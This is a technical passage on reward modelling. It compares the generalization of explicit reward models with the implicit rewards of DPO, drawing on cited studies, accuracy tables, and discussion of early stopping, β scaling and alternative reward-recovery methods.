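An explicit reward model has an extra output layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared such models with the implicit rewards of DPO, at sizes of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On data like the training set, the two were about equally accurate, and the explicit model was ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead more than 90 per cent of the time. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 per cent on average and by 7 per cent at most.

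The gap also affected training. In an experiment with Gemma-2B, Lin and colleagues sampled eight responses to each new prompt, used a reward to choose the best and worst, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. After two rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 per cent to 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward and to 11.1 per cent with the implicit one. This procedure uses only the reward's ranking of responses to the same prompt, so a scale error cannot explain the difference.

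Distortion from early stopping could explain some of it. While choosing their settings, Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-7B for one, two and three epochs and measured the implicit reward's accuracy on validation data from the same source.

| β | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.1% | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| 0.03 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 80.0% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
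| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 79.1% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 80.0% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

At the lower learning rate, training beyond one epoch raised accuracy by up to 2.4 percentage points, which suggests the one-epoch models had not finished learning the ranking. At the higher rate, the third epoch lowered accuracy by about 1 point. No setting reached the explicit model's best score of 81.4 per cent. So longer training removed some of the error on familiar data, but this sweep does not show whether it would have helped on data from other sources.

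*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) identifies a cause that more training would not remove. An explicit reward model can treat two responses alike if their internal representations are similar, even if they share no words. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the probability of "yes" after a prompt can lower that of "certainly", although both express the same answer.

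Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for one-token responses when training changes only the final layer, which converts representations into token probabilities. If neither response in a new pair appeared in the training data, their implicit rewards stay equal throughout training. Accuracy on such pairs therefore stays at 50 per cent, even in the limit where the model fits the training set perfectly. Im and Li's guarantee for short DPO runs is consistent with this because it covers new prompts with the same responses as in training.

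In a test with longer responses and all the weights trained, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 per cent of the time. The scale of the implicit reward can't explain this failure, because multiplying by a positive number never reverses a ranking, and an unfinished fit can't explain it either, because the models had already learned the training responses.

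The disadvantage does not appear in every setting. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then tested them on similar data, on paraphrased or translated responses, and on mathematics and code.

| Test data | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same prompts, reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
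| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The gap of more than 10 points on similar data is much larger than the one Lin and colleagues found, perhaps because the models and training settings differed. Training length is hard to match between the two kinds of reward. In Razin and colleagues' equations, one gradient step changes an implicit reward in proportion to β², but the change in an explicit reward does not depend on β. The same number of steps at the same learning rate can therefore leave the implicit reward much further from convergence. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the settings for each kind of reward separately.

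Razin and colleagues also compared the gap between the rewards of the two responses in each pair. They divided each gap by the standard deviation of that model's rewards on the test data, since the raw scales were arbitrary. Explicit rewards still had larger gaps. This normalisation cancels any constant error in a model's reward scale, including one caused by early stopping, so the results cannot show whether the nominal β gave the right scale.

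### Other ways of recovering a reward

Some methods do not use the nominal β. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) uses max-margin inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward from an RLHF-trained model. It trains a linear layer on the base model's internal representations to give a reward that distinguishes the trained model's outputs from those of other policies. An incorrect β cannot affect the scale of this reward. But the method treats the trained model as an expert at the task, and a run that stopped early may be a poor example of what its reward favours.

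*LC-ERD* (2026) recovers what it calls an endogenous reward from the raw scores (logits) that a language model gives to possible next tokens. Its proof equates these scores with the values of an optimal policy in reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. This in effect assumes a temperature of 1, because the model's probabilities are the softmax of the same scores. The proof compares the optimal solutions of two training problems, so it does not show that the scores equal these values in a model that stopped training before reaching the optimum.

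Search among candidate responses is less sensitive to these assumptions. *AgentRM* (2025) compared explicit rewards, implicit rewards and a language-model judge for guiding agents' search for solutions to a task, and found that the explicit reward worked best. When such a search only ranks candidates for the same task, correcting the implicit reward's overall scale would not change which one it selects.
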